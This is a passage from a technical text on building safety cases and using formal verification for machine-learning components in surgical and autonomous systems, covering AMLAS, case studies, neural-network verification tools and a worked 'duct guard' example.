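Engineers often draw these elements in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A rectangle holds a claim, which GSN calls a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which explains how a claim breaks down into smaller ones. A circle refers to evidence, and a rounded box gives context. An oval marked A holds an assumption, and an oval marked J holds a justification. One kind of arrow means "supported by" and another means "in the context of". The reader starts at the top goal and follows the arrows down until each branch ends in a circle. A small diamond under a goal marks a branch that is still undeveloped.

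GSN also has a black square, the assurance claim point, which marks where the reader needs a further argument for trusting something in the diagram. In *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues put six of these around a single claim about a network, covering things like the training data, the test data and the requirements. For a learned component, most of the difficult reasoning is in these supporting arguments.

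Drawing a safety case as a diagram makes gaps in the argument easier to find. But an arrow in the diagram shows only that the writer thinks one claim supports another, not that it does.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the York method, combines a development process with a set of GSN patterns, which are ready-made arguments with blanks for the details of a particular system. The university first published it in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the method through an invented example in which a car's network has to recognise stop signs.

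| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets its share of the system's safety requirements in a defined environment | Descriptions of the system, the component and the environment |
| 2. Requirements | The requirements written for the network preserve the intent of the component's safety requirements | Expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | The data are good enough to develop and verify the network | Data requirements, a log of how the team produced the data, and checks against the requirements |
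| 4. Model learning | The developers built the network in a suitable way, and it meets its requirements on their own test data | Development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The network meets its requirements on data that played no part in development | Independent tests, and proofs where these are possible |
| 6. Deployment | The installed component still meets its safety requirements | Hardware and software checks, integration tests and plans for monitoring |

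Teams go back to earlier stages when they need to. For example, a failed verification test may send them back to collect more data.

During scoping, engineers decide how much protection the learned component must provide. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the component's requirement can be looser if a conventional part provides a backup, and it should account for any human oversight and the weaknesses of that oversight. In the car example, the detector must find a stop sign in 95% of frames when the sign is within 80 metres. False detections must occur in less than 1% of frames, and the detector must place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

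These figures can be judged only together with the rest of the car. At 30 frames a second, a 1% rate would mean a false stop sign about every three seconds, so the braking software has to ignore isolated detections. If engineers calculate the 95% across all signs together, a detector could miss one sign in twenty completely and still pass.

The weakest step in scoping is the AMLAS pattern's assumption that the system's requirements are correct. The safety case for the whole system has to support that assumption. For the duct guard, the 2% limit depends on an estimate of how many misses surgeons catch. If that estimate is too high, the limit is too loose, and an otherwise perfect AMLAS case would still support it.

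In the requirements stage, engineers restate the component's requirements in terms that apply to a network. AMLAS calls for at least performance requirements, which set a score the network must reach, and robustness requirements, which set the range of conditions in which it must reach that score. The stop-sign detector needs a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This standard score combines missed signs, false detections and the overlap between the network's box and the correct one. The detector must reach 0.90 in various amounts of rain, fog, glare and daylight, and with signs that are damaged or partly hidden.

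The weak point here is the translation between the hazard and the score, because they are in different units. Paterson and colleagues propose to justify the threshold by showing that any box that fails the overlap test also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. But that shows only that the test is no stricter than necessary. The safety case needs the converse, that any box that places a sign more than 1.2 metres out also fails the overlap test. Even this would not be enough if the score is an average, since many well-placed boxes can offset a few bad ones.

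For the data, the team writes requirements under four headings:

- **Relevance.** The examples resemble what the component will meet in use. In the car example, the team removes irrelevant signs from images taken in Germany because the car will drive in Britain.
- **Completeness.** The examples cover the conditions in the robustness requirements.
- **Accuracy.** The labels and measurements are correct to within stated limits.
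- **Balance.** Each class has enough examples.

Completeness is the hardest to establish. The car example has six features with three or four settings each, which gives 1,728 combinations, and the data requirement calls for samples of every viable combination. The data included too little heavy rain, so the team added synthetic images. The more serious weakness is that data can be complete only relative to a list of features that somebody wrote. A team working on gallbladder surgery would probably list smoke, bleeding and inflammation. Before Protserov and colleagues published their results, that team might well have left out the position of the surgeon's instruments, which the Protserov network relied on.

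During model learning, developers train many candidate networks and record their decisions in a log. Picardi and colleagues introduced the log because developers commonly change settings by hand until the results improve, a practice the paper considers unacceptable for safety-related work. A log can provide evidence of careful development, but that doesn't guarantee a good network. The internal test results also probably overstate performance, because developers use them to choose among the candidates, and the best of many scores is partly luck. The choice also affects safety, since one candidate may miss fewer stop signs while another reports fewer false ones. For the duct guard, somebody must decide at this stage how many unnecessary power cuts to accept to avoid one miss.

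For verification, a separate team tests the chosen network on data withheld from the developers. The team over-represents difficult and rare cases to help it find faults, so the failure rate on these data is not the failure rate in use. A network that misses the duct in 5% of approaches chosen for their difficulty might miss it in far fewer than 2% of ordinary ones. The duct guard therefore needs a second set of recordings, in which difficult approaches are as common as in real operations.

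Verification can include proof as well as testing. Paterson and colleagues describe DeepCert, a tool that can establish how much simulated fog it takes to change a network's answer. The guarantee applies to the images in the verification set, and its value depends on how closely the simulated fog resembles real fog. They acknowledge that such methods cannot yet handle many networks used in industry.

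The last stage is deployment. The computer used in surgery needs a lighter version of the network, with its weights stored less precisely, so the team repeats the verification tests on that computer. The team also plans how to detect problems during use. This plan is the weakest part because it is a promise about the future. A program that monitors the duct guard during surgery has no independent source for the duct's location. Habli and colleagues note the same problem for image classifiers in general.

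Slower monitoring by people can reveal problems that nobody was looking for. Hospitals already use a prostate cancer diagnosis system that has an AMLAS safety case. Paterson and colleagues report that deploying it revealed a hazard the original analysis had missed. The software could correctly classify a sample as positive but mark too little of the tissue on its map. The team then had to re-evaluate its hazard analysis.

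### Whether meeting the requirements makes a component safe

AMLAS treats data as a way of encoding the specification. The examples define the task, the performance requirement limits how often the component may be wrong, and the robustness requirement sets the conditions in which that limit applies. Together these are much weaker than a specification, because two networks could meet all of them and mark different tissue in the same frame, and none of the requirements would determine which was right.

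Meeting the requirements therefore implies safety only if the hazard analysis is right, the network's requirements preserve the intent of that analysis, the test data resemble real use, and real use does not change. Paterson and colleagues list three questions as still open: how to define precise metrics for safety requirements (stage two), how to justify the data properties from a safety perspective (stage three), and how to monitor whether the evidence remains valid (stage six).

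The artificial pancreas is an example of how a model can score well and still behave incorrectly. The device measures the blood glucose of a person with diabetes and adjusts an insulin pump. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for a version in which a small network predicts glucose over the next 30 minutes and a conventional controller sets the dose. As with the duct guard, this design allows two separate arguments, that the controller is safe if the predictions are accurate and that the predictions are good enough.

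The network was trained on data from simulated patients. Its root mean square error was 3.03 mg/dL, well within the limit of 12 mg/dL set by its main performance requirement. Formal verification was then used to check whether the network had learned some basic physiology, for example that glucose rises after a large meal and doesn't jump by more than 40 mg/dL in five minutes. The network violated every property checked.

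One likely reason is that the error was averaged over mostly ordinary data. Glucose was in the normal range in 99.75% of the samples and dangerously low in only 0.11%. Too much insulin is most dangerous when glucose is low, so the average barely reflects the error in the cases that matter most. A verifier also searches the whole permitted range of inputs, including combinations that never appeared in the data.

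Some of the failures may be due to the properties themselves. Bagheri and colleagues used the same formula for two different requirements about the delay before insulin takes effect. The formula requires predicted glucose, after a large dose, to be outside the normal range at the first five time steps and back inside it at the sixth. A correct prediction for a patient whose glucose stayed normal throughout would violate it. The researchers acknowledge that choosing thresholds requires advice from physicians.

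They then narrowed the input ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error until some properties held. One property about meals held when all the past readings were exactly 180 mg/dL, but failed when they could vary between 180 and 183. A larger network satisfied this property in both cases but failed another that the smaller one had satisfied. Proofs of properties chosen this way give only weak support to a safety claim, for the same reason that manufacturers should set performance requirements before they see test results.

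### What published cases leave unsupported

Bagheri and colleagues acknowledged other gaps in the pancreas case. The training data contained nobody over 118 kg, no elderly patients and no exercise. They also removed 10 of the 30 simulated patients because their data included negative glucose values, which are impossible. They assumed the sensor and the pump were safe, and left the claim about deployment undeveloped.

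A much more complete case exists for SMIRK, an emergency brake that stops a car when its network recognises a pedestrian. In *Ergo, SMIRK is safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2023) followed AMLAS from beginning to end and released both the software and the safety case. They believe theirs was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people who had not developed it. AMLAS requires 34 items of evidence. The safety case was large even though they deliberately chose very narrow operating conditions.

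SMIRK runs only in a simulator, so its safety case does not support a claim about real roads. Borg and colleagues found that synthetic data particularly limit the value of negative examples, which are images without a pedestrian. This is probably because a simulator contains only the objects its designers put there, while a real street has many other things a network could mistake for a person. A simulated abdomen would have the same problem if its designers left out the scarred or fatty tissue that a network might mistake for bile duct.

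They relied on testing because it is much more mature than formal verification for networks like theirs. They also warn that a project team has to agree on the score it uses to choose the final network, because this score determines how the team balances one kind of error against another.

In 2019, Picardi and colleagues published an argument pattern for software that diagnoses retinal diseases, and they generalised it a year later. The pattern's top claim is that the network meets its safety requirements in a defined operating context. They stress that good performance alone does not establish this. The pattern is a template, so manufacturers have to supply the evidence themselves.

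The examples that accompany the pattern show how easily a claim can weaken as it is turned into more specific requirements and evidence. In one example, the component must be able to identify conditions from scans taken in British hospitals. This becomes a requirement to gather data from all four models of MRI scanner used there, and the evidence is that the training set contains scans from all four. A single scan from the fourth model would satisfy this requirement without showing that the component can identify conditions from that model's scans.

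None of these cases supports a claim about patients under treatment.

### What manufacturers said about AMLAS

*Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) compares AMLAS with what two manufacturers were already doing. Staff at NHS Digital, which then ran the English health service's information systems, worked with each manufacturer in three one-hour workshops. Manufacturer A's software helps radiologists to read mammograms, and Manufacturer B's identifies patients who are likely to need unplanned hospital care. The review is more useful as a description of practice than as a test of AMLAS, because it covers only two companies, its authors include staff of two medical technology companies and one of the creators of AMLAS, and the York programme that produced AMLAS funded it.

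Both manufacturers said they could follow the method, but they mostly judged safety by performance scores. Manufacturer A found it hard to separate safety from performance, since a more accurate decision is a safer one. It accepted, though, that safety in the wider system involves more than the scores. Neither manufacturer explicitly derived the network's requirements from hazards in the whole system.

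Manufacturer B's targets illustrate the problem. One was an "area under the curve" above 0.80, which means that more than 80% of the time, the software scores a patient who will need unplanned care higher than one who won't. This target doesn't limit how many patients needing unplanned care the software misses, because that depends on the score at which staff act. Another target was no missed cases linked to extreme events such as death. This target does come from a hazard, but no finite test can establish that the software will never miss such a case.

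Manufacturer B said that additional data for independent verification could be hard to obtain, and that engineers may see safety work as a distraction from their main job. Participants wanted software to fill in most of the logs automatically. Neither company set the explicit safety requirements for its data that AMLAS prescribes.

Laher and colleagues also identified gaps in AMLAS. It had no stage after deployment and did not explicitly involve the hospital in installing the component. They could not settle which of the four data properties should cover distribution shift, a difference between the data used in development and the data the component meets in use. Manufacturer B wanted a specific check for unfair performance in disadvantaged groups. The 2025 account of AMLAS includes more on monitoring, but the method's creators still describe assurance throughout a component's life as future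 work. The NHS has since published supplementary guidance on using AMLAS in healthcare.

### What newer methods add

AMLAS covers one component, and *The BIG Argument* places that component's safety case inside a larger one. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The larger case has an ethical argument at the top, which depends on an argument about the safety of the whole system, which in turn depends on an argument about each model. For a model with a specific purpose, such as the duct guard's network, the argument about the model is an AMLAS case. General-purpose models, such as large language models, have a separate argument pattern.

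The system argument has to show how the requirements follow from hazards, which AMLAS leaves as an assumption. It also has to show that the system remains sufficiently safe outside its defined operating context, whereas AMLAS mostly covers use within that context. The duct guard's manufacturer would therefore have to argue that the system remains sufficiently safe if a surgeon uses the guard in a liver operation, as well as stating that it should not be used in one.

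Habli and colleagues warn that how people work may differ from written procedure. In their example, a hospital's rules require a nurse to have a written prescription before giving a drug, but in an emergency the doctor may write it afterwards. Software that required the prescription first could delay treatment. For the duct guard, a team that watched real operations might find that surgeons routinely switch instruments in a way that hides the printed pattern.

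At the ethical level, the manufacturer has to argue that the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed. An average injury rate can't show this, because it can hide a much higher risk for some patients, such as those with badly inflamed gallbladders. The ethical argument has to justify any such difference or lead to a stricter requirement. Habli and colleagues concede that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements.

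Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies to work out how people build safety cases for AI. They focus mainly on generative systems and agents, whose developers often discover what a system can do only after training it. A supplier may also change the underlying model without telling the company that uses it. The researchers classify claims, arguments and evidence by type, then combine these into templates and reusable patterns for recurring problems, including frequent updates and evaluation when there is no reliable correct answer to compare against.

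Most of this is less urgent for the duct guard, which does one job and whose manufacturer controls every update. But it too lacks an agreed correct answer, because surgeons disagree about where the duct is. Lee and colleagues point out that in such cases people often argue that a system is no worse than some baseline, sometimes without setting an explicit threshold. The sepsis requirement that dose changes be "close" to clinicians' practice had this fault. Lee and colleagues also recommend stating the conditions under which each claim holds and specifying which changes require a revision of the safety case. This is sensible, but their worked example is a government system for evaluating tenders, so it offers no direct evidence that the method would improve a safety case for surgery.

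### The duct guard's argument

The outline below gives the duct guard's argument in words instead of GSN shapes. Each item supports the claim it is indented under, except the context and assumptions, which limit that claim. Bracketed labels show where the argument depends on proof, statistics, experiments or monitoring.

- **Top claim:** The duct guard is acceptably safe for gallbladder removal in the stated operating conditions.
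  - Context: the conditions name the hospitals, cameras, instruments and kinds of patient.
  - Context: "acceptably safe" means at most 1 bile duct injury from the cautery in 10,000 operations, and false power cuts below a set limit.
  - Assumption: the hazard analysis has not missed another serious way in which the guard could cause harm.
  - Strategy: an injury requires an approach, a miss by the guard and a failure by the surgeon to catch it, so limit each of these. Then limit the harm from false cuts, and show that the limits continue to hold.
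  - **Claim 1:** The cautery tip comes close to the duct in at most 1 operation in 20.
    - Evidence (statistics): a count from recorded operations at the named hospitals.
    - Evidence (monitoring): the same count once surgeons have the guard, since they may work closer to the duct when they trust it.
  - **Claim 2:** The guard leaves the cautery live within the margin of the real duct in at most 2% of approaches.
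    - **Claim 2.1:** Given a correct mark and tip position, the controller cuts the power within 50 ms of receiving the frame, and keeps it off until several frames in a row show a safe distance.
      - Evidence (proof): the controller's program does this for every possible mark and tip position.
      - Evidence (experiments): bench tests with a frozen picture, a covered pattern and a stuck power switch.
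    - **Claim 2.2:** The network marks the side of the duct that faces the tip accurately enough in at least 98% of approaches.
      - Context: a panel of surgeons judges where the duct is, and the results include its split votes.
      - Evidence (statistics): results on recorded approaches that the developers never saw, with difficult cases as common as in real use.
      - Evidence (proof): small changes in brightness do not move the mark in the tested frames.
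      - Evidence (experiments): the mark stays in place when an instrument moves and the tissue does not.
      - Evidence: the data report and the development log.
    - **Claim 2.3:** The installed network performs as it did in the tests.
      - Evidence (experiments): the same tests, repeated on the operating-room equipment.
  - **Claim 3:** Surgeons notice and stop in time in at least 9 out of 10 of the guard's misses.
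    - Evidence (experiments): surgeons on a simulator face misses that the network really made.
    - Evidence (monitoring): reviews of misses in recorded operations after release.
  - **Claim 4:** False power cuts stay below the set limit and do not prevent surgeons from controlling bleeding.
    - Evidence (statistics): the rate of false cuts in recorded operations.
    - Evidence (experiments): surgeons on a simulator lose power while sealing a vessel.
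  - **Claim 5:** The first four claims remain true during use.
    - Evidence (monitoring): regular audits of approaches, misses, false cuts and occasions when surgeons switch the guard off.
    - Evidence (monitoring): a procedure for repeating the relevant tests after any change to the network, camera or instruments.

The proof under Claim 2.1 can be close to certain because it concerns the marked duct and a short program. Claim 2.2 connects the mark to the real duct, and support for that step has to come mostly from the statistical evidence. The data report and the development log have no label because they cannot establish the 98% figure, but they give reviewers reasons to believe that the test result is not a fluke or a product of unsuitable data.

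The 98% in Claim 2.2 still leaves the whole 2% allowance to the network, with none for hardware failures. In a real safety case, the manufacturer would have to estimate how often the hardware fails and set a stricter limit for the network.

Claims 2 and 3 also depend on each other, which the outline doesn't show. The surgeons in the experiment catch 9 out of 10 misses made by one particular network. Suppose the manufacturer retrains the network and it now misses the duct in only 1% of approaches. Retraining may have removed the obvious mistakes that surgeons caught easily and left the ones that surgeons also overlook. If surgeons now catch only 5 in 10 misses, the injury rate rises from 1 to 2.5 in 10,000 operations, even though the network misses the duct less often. After retraining, the manufacturer has to repeat the experiment with surgeons as well as the tests of the network.

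## What formal methods can prove about a learned component

Two items in the duct guard's argument are labeled "proof". One is about the controller's timing, and the other is about how small changes in brightness affect the network's mark. Engineers could test both claims, but testing covers only the cases they try. Formal verification mathematically proves that a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated property in every case the model allows.

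A formal proof needs a model of the system, a property to prove and a procedure that covers every case. For a surgical instrument's controller, the model might state how fast the instrument tip can move and how often a camera frame arrives. The property might be that the tip never touches a marked duct while the cautery is on. The procedure can be algebra on paper, or a program that divides the problem into cases and checks each one. If the model is wrong, even a valid proof may not apply to the device in the operating room.

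The conventional parts around a network are the easiest to prove things about, because engineers can state exactly what those parts should do.

### A software boundary for a skull-surgery robot

In *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues (2013) analysed the control software of a robot for operations at the base of the skull. The robot has no learned component. The surgeon and the robot hold the tool together, and the robot converts the force of the surgeon's push into a velocity. Before the operation, the surgeon marks the boundary of the safe volume with flat planes called virtual fixtures, which the software should prevent the tool from crossing. The designers had tried the robot on a cadaver before the analysis.

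Next to each plane is a slow zone of thickness D. When the tool is heading for the plane, the algorithm reduces only the part of the velocity that points at it:

new velocity = v − (1 − d/D)(v · n)n

Here v is the velocity that the surgeon's push would otherwise produce, d is the distance to the plane, and n is a unit vector pointing from the plane to the safe side. The formula leaves v unchanged at the outer edge of the zone, where d equals D, and removes all movement towards the plane when d is 0.

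The property is that a tool starting on the safe side of every plane stays there, whatever the surgeon does, for any number of planes at any angle. A tool at position p is on the safe side of a plane through the point r if (p − r) · n ≥ 0, where n is the plane's normal, pointing toward the safe side. Few requirements in surgery are this easy to write down, but finding a design that met this one still took several attempts.

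Kouskoulas and colleagues first modelled a robot that reacts instantly. They used KeYmaera, a program for proving properties of systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion, to prove this version safe for a single plane. But the real software reads its sensors, makes a decision, then cannot react again for up to 18.2 ms. A fast tool might cross the whole slow zone in that time, so they made the algorithm predict the tool's path over the delay. They sorted the possible paths into seven patterns, four that need no action and three that need braking. They then used KeYmaera to prove the new version safe, again for a single plane.

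The algorithm was unsafe with several planes. Suppose two planes form a narrow wedge, like a floor and a low sloping ceiling, and the surgeon pushes the tool steeply down and slightly towards the edge where they meet. This movement approaches the floor and leaves the ceiling, so the algorithm removes the downward part. The remaining horizontal movement runs into the ceiling, and correcting for that sends the tool back towards the floor. The tool can then slip out through the edge. The designers had noticed an irregularity at acute angles but were unsure whether it had any practical effect.

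The final design multiplies the whole velocity by a number between 0 and 1 instead of subtracting part of it. This shortens a movement without changing its direction, so braking for one plane cannot push the tool through another. However, it also slows sideways movement whenever the tool is heading for a plane. KeYmaeraD, a related program, checked the proof for any number of planes in 70 minutes on a laptop. The proof has 140 main cases and 156,024 steps.

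The proof assumes that the factor converting force into velocity is constant, but in the real robot it varies with the force. The proof also covers only the design, so it would not reveal a mistake in the code. It shows that the tool stays on the safe side of the planes, but this would hold even if the surgeon had placed a plane on the wrong side of an artery. Misplaced boundaries are a bigger problem for the duct guard, because a network locates the duct anew in every frame.

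### Bounds on a two-neuron network

Networks are harder to analyse mainly because they are so large. The arithmetic in each neuron is simple. A typical neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative.

A hypothetical network classifies one spot as duct or not duct from its brightness x. Neuron A outputs 2x and neuron B outputs 4x − 2, with negative values replaced by zero. The network marks the spot as duct if A − B is greater than 0.5. At a brightness of 0.5, A is 1 and B is 0, so the network marks the spot as duct.

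An engineer can use bound propagation to check whether this holds for every brightness between 0.4 and 0.6. The engineer passes the whole range through the network, instead of a single number, and works out the lowest and highest value that each neuron could produce.

| Brightness | A | B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
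| 0.5 to 0.6 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.6 to 1.2 |

The top row is not enough for a proof, because it gives a lower bound of only 0.4 for A − B. That bound combines the lowest value of A, which occurs at a brightness of 0.4, with the highest value of B, which occurs at 0.6, and one spot cannot have both brightnesses. Splitting the brightness range in half gives a tighter bound of 0.6, which completes the proof.

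A tighter bound makes the split unnecessary. Between 0.4 and 0.6, B is at most the straight line 2x − 0.8, so A − B is at least 2x − (2x − 0.8) = 0.8. When a property is false, the same kind of search can find a counterexample. For example, if the brightness may range from 0.2 to 0.8, at 0.8 A is 1.6, B is 1.2 and the difference is 0.4, so the network no longer marks the spot.

The property in this example is local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input do not change the output. A network f is robust at an image x, for changes of size ε, if f(x′) = f(x) for every image x′ whose pixel values each differ from those in x by at most ε.

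This definition does not require the network's answer to be correct. If the network mistakes fat for duct, a proof of robustness shows that it will keep making that mistake when the brightness changes slightly. A proof for 1,000 recorded frames also does not cover the next patient's frames. The brightness proof under Claim 2.2 is therefore weak support for the 98% figure, although it does show that slight flicker will not make the mark jump about in the recorded frames.

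### How large a network the tools can handle

Splitting soon takes a lot of computation. Each neuron whose sum could be either positive or negative may double the number of cases, so 20 such neurons can produce more than a million.

Researchers compare their tools at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams submitted tools that year. α,β-CROWN came first, as it had the year before. It uses straight-line bounds like the one above, tightens them by optimisation, and splits the problem where the bounds are still too loose.

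The 2026 competition kept several older sets of problems, including those for the large image classifier VGGNet16 and for small vision transformers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives sizes for some of these sets.

| Network | Task | Parameters | Input values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Detecting aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
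| Vision transformers | Classifying small photographs | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Traffic-sign networks | Classifying road signs | 905,000–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 |
| CIFAR-100 networks | Classifying small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying photographs | 138 million | About 150,000 |

These are the sizes of the problems that the organisers set, and a tool may run out of time on any of them. VGGNet16 is the largest network, with 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves far less to check than one might expect for a network of that size. The vision transformers are small because their designers cut them down to two or three layers to make verification feasible. These transformers classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and the proofs allow each pixel value to change by 1/255 of its range,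 far less than smoke or a moving light changes a surgical image.

The images that Protserov and colleagues used have 110,592 input values, which is within the range of the competition's problems. But a network that marks the duct gives an answer for every pixel, and a proof about the whole mark has to bound all of these answers together. NNV, one of the competing tools, has a method for such networks, so it may be feasible to prove how the duct guard responds to tiny changes in one recorded frame. Proving something about every frame a camera could deliver would go well beyond the competition's problems.

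The tools can also be wrong. A team loses 150 points for a false result and gains 10 for a correct one, and one set of problems is meant only to catch tools that claim to prove false properties. Part of the difficulty is that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Organisers used to accept counterexamples that broke the problem's limits by a small amount, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must satisfy the input limits exactly. If it meets the output condition only to within 0.0001, it earns points but cannot discredit another tool's proof.

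For the same reason, a proof about the duct guard's original network does not automatically cover the lighter version on the operating-room computer. The manufacturer has to verify the version it installs or prove that the two always agree closely enough for the original proof to hold.

### Verified policies for surgical robots

Verification is more practical when a network has few inputs. Two surgical studies from the University of Verona took advantage of this. Both verified policies (the functions that choose a robot's next action) trained by reinforcement learning in simulation.

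*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (Pore, Corsi and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network that controls a robot arm as it grasps the fat over a kidney and lifts it to expose a tumour. The network receives no images, only eight numbers, including the instrument's position and its distance from the target. Eleven properties limit the arm's movement in different directions as it approaches and lifts. Each states that, for given ranges of the inputs, the network must not choose a particular unsafe action. The team checked these properties by passing the ranges through the network and splitting them wherever the result was unclear, much as in the two-neuron example.

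The team also measured the violation rate, the share of the input range over which a policy broke each property. A policy trained without safety penalties had an average rate of 27.02%. Adding a penalty for collisions and for leaving the safe workspace reduced the average to 3.07%, and the policy exposed the tumour almost as well (0.41 compared with 0.42, out of 1).

The safer policy met nine of the eleven properties completely, but it violated one of the other two in 24.4% of the range. That property protects the side where the spine is. This violation is the most important result, and the average obscures it. A policy trained on only three of the properties satisfied those three everywhere but violated another throughout its range, so satisfying the properties used in training is not enough to establish safety.

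The violation rate measures the share of possible inputs that lead to a violation, while the probability of a violation also depends on how often the robot meets each input. Pore and colleagues describe the rate as an upper bound on that probability, but the probability can be higher. If the arm spent half its time in the 24.4% of inputs that lead to a violation, it would violate the property half the time. In 1,000 simulated runs the safer policy rarely entered states that cause a violation, so the probability was probably low in the simulator, but that evidence comes from testing and not from the proof.

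*Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (Corsi, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) used formal verification to choose between policies for steering a simulated endoscope through the colon. Each camera image was reduced to a grid of 16 brightness values to keep verification manageable. A bright area usually means that the wall is close, so there were four properties, one each for up, down, left and right, requiring the endoscope not to steer in that direction when that edge of the image is bright and the rest is not.

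The study compared 300 policies from ordinary training with 300 from training that also limited contact with the wall. It counted how many policies broke each property at least once but did not report violation rates.

| Property | Ordinary policies that break it | Contact-limited policies that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Do not steer up into a bright edge | 300 | 221 |
| Do not steer down into a bright edge | 246 | 198 |
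| Do not steer left into a bright edge | 80 | 53 |
| Do not steer right into a bright edge | 167 | 161 |
| Policies that satisfy all four | 0 | 3 |

Both kinds of training produced policies that reached the end of every simulated colon, so success at the task did not reveal these failures. In one counterexample, a change of 0.18 in one of the 16 values turned a safe action into an unsafe one. Choosing 3 policies out of 300 is also more defensible with proofs than with test scores, because a valid proof about one policy holds regardless of how many others failed.

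Corsi and colleagues call the three policies "completely safe", which overstates the result. The properties don't cover brightness values between 0.6 and 0.8, or an image that is bright all over, which may occur when the camera faces the colon wall. The policy also controls only the steering, while the endoscope moves forward at a constant 3 mm per second. A policy could satisfy all four properties and still drive the endoscope straight into the wall. A proof that rules this out would have to cover how the endoscope, the network and the colon interact over time, and would need a trustworthy model of how the colon moves.

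More recent work produces the same basic outputs. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), a verification tool can produce a counterexample, a guarantee about which states the system can reach, or a list of the unsafe regions, which is essentially what Pore and colleagues measured. Another approach leaves the policy unverified and corrects its actions while the robot is working.

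### Guards that act during use

A runtime guard is a simpler, separately checked mechanism that blocks or limits a learned component's output during use. Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, applied one to surgical policies, including some trained by reinforcement learning and some by imitating demonstrations. The guard changes the policy's action as little as possible while keeping the robot out of no-go zones and within limits on its behaviour.

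The guard uses a control barrier function, a quantity that is positive while the robot is safe. In the simplest case, this is the instrument's distance from the no-go zone, and the guard limits the speed of approach to a fixed multiple of that distance. If the multiple were 5 per second, for example, the instrument could approach at up to 20 mm per second when it is 4 mm away, at up to 5 mm per second when it is 1 mm away, and not at all at the edge. As long as the guard enforces this limit, the instrument cannot enter the zone. The proof does not depend on the learned policy, so the policy can be as complicated as its developers like.

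The proof depends on knowing where the zone is and how the robot and tissue will respond to a command. Hu and colleagues predict the response with a learned model and design the guard to allow for uncertainty in that model. If the model's actual error is greater than the allowance, the guarantee no longer applies.

The safest guard gets its information from a source independent of the learned component. Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, outline a safety case for a hypothetical robot that surveys a pond of nuclear waste and uses a learned image classifier to navigate. Thin whiskers surround the robot, and when one touches something, it opens a switch that cuts power to the propellers. Anderson and Dennis consider it infeasible at present to base a safety claim on the classifier, so they base one on the whiskers, which are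 simple enough to analyse fully. They also want the whiskers to trigger rarely, because frequent stops wear out parts and encourage operators to disable the whiskers. The duct guard's limit on false power cuts exists for a similar reason.

The duct guard's controller is almost as simple as the whiskers, but it relies entirely on the network's mark to detect the duct, whereas the whiskers detect a wall by touching it.

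### The duct guard proof

The controller cuts the power within 50 ms of receiving a frame in which the measured distance between the tip and the marked duct is below the margin. Proving that it does so before contact requires further assumptions, and the figures in them are invented. The margin is 5 mm, and frames arrive 40 ms apart, each showing the scene as it is on arrival. The tip moves at no more than 20 mm per second relative to the tissue, and the mark stays fixed to the tissue between frames. The measured distance exceeds the true distance to the mark by at most 0.5 mm.

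The proof then runs as follows:

1. Take the last frame in which the measured distance was at least 5 mm. The true distance to the mark was then at least 4.5 mm.
2. The next frame arrives within 40 ms and shows a distance below the margin. The power is off within another 50 ms.
3. In those 90 ms the tip travels at most 1.8 mm. This is the stopping distance.
4. The tip is therefore still at least 2.7 mm from the mark when the power goes off.
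5. The power stays off until several frames in a row show a safe distance, and then the argument starts again from step 1.

If no frame ever shows a distance below the margin, the tip has at most 40 ms between frames, in which it can travel only 0.8 mm. In general, the power stops before contact whenever

stopping distance + position error < margin

With these figures, 1.8 + 0.5 = 2.3 mm, which is less than 5 mm. The result holds for every path the surgeon's hand can take within the speed limit, just as the skull-robot proof holds for every push.

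Writing out the proof also exposes an easy mistake, which is to count only the controller's 50 ms. That allows 1 mm for the stopping distance but leaves out the 0.8 mm the tip can travel while waiting for the next frame. Any delay inside the camera would add to this distance. If heat also spreads 2 mm from the tip, the total is 4.3 mm, which leaves only 0.7 mm of the margin.

Every distance in the proof is measured to the duct as the network marks it. Suppose the near edge of the mark is 3 mm too far from the tip, as in the hazard analysis. The tip may then be only 1.5 mm from the real duct in the last frame that looks safe, and it can travel 1.8 mm before the power goes off. It can therefore touch the duct while still live, even though every step of the proof is correct. A wider margin would absorb a 3 mm error but make the controller cut the power unnecessarily more often. No margin helps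 if the network marks nothing, because the controller then has no distance to compare with the margin.

### Whether proof can close the specification gap

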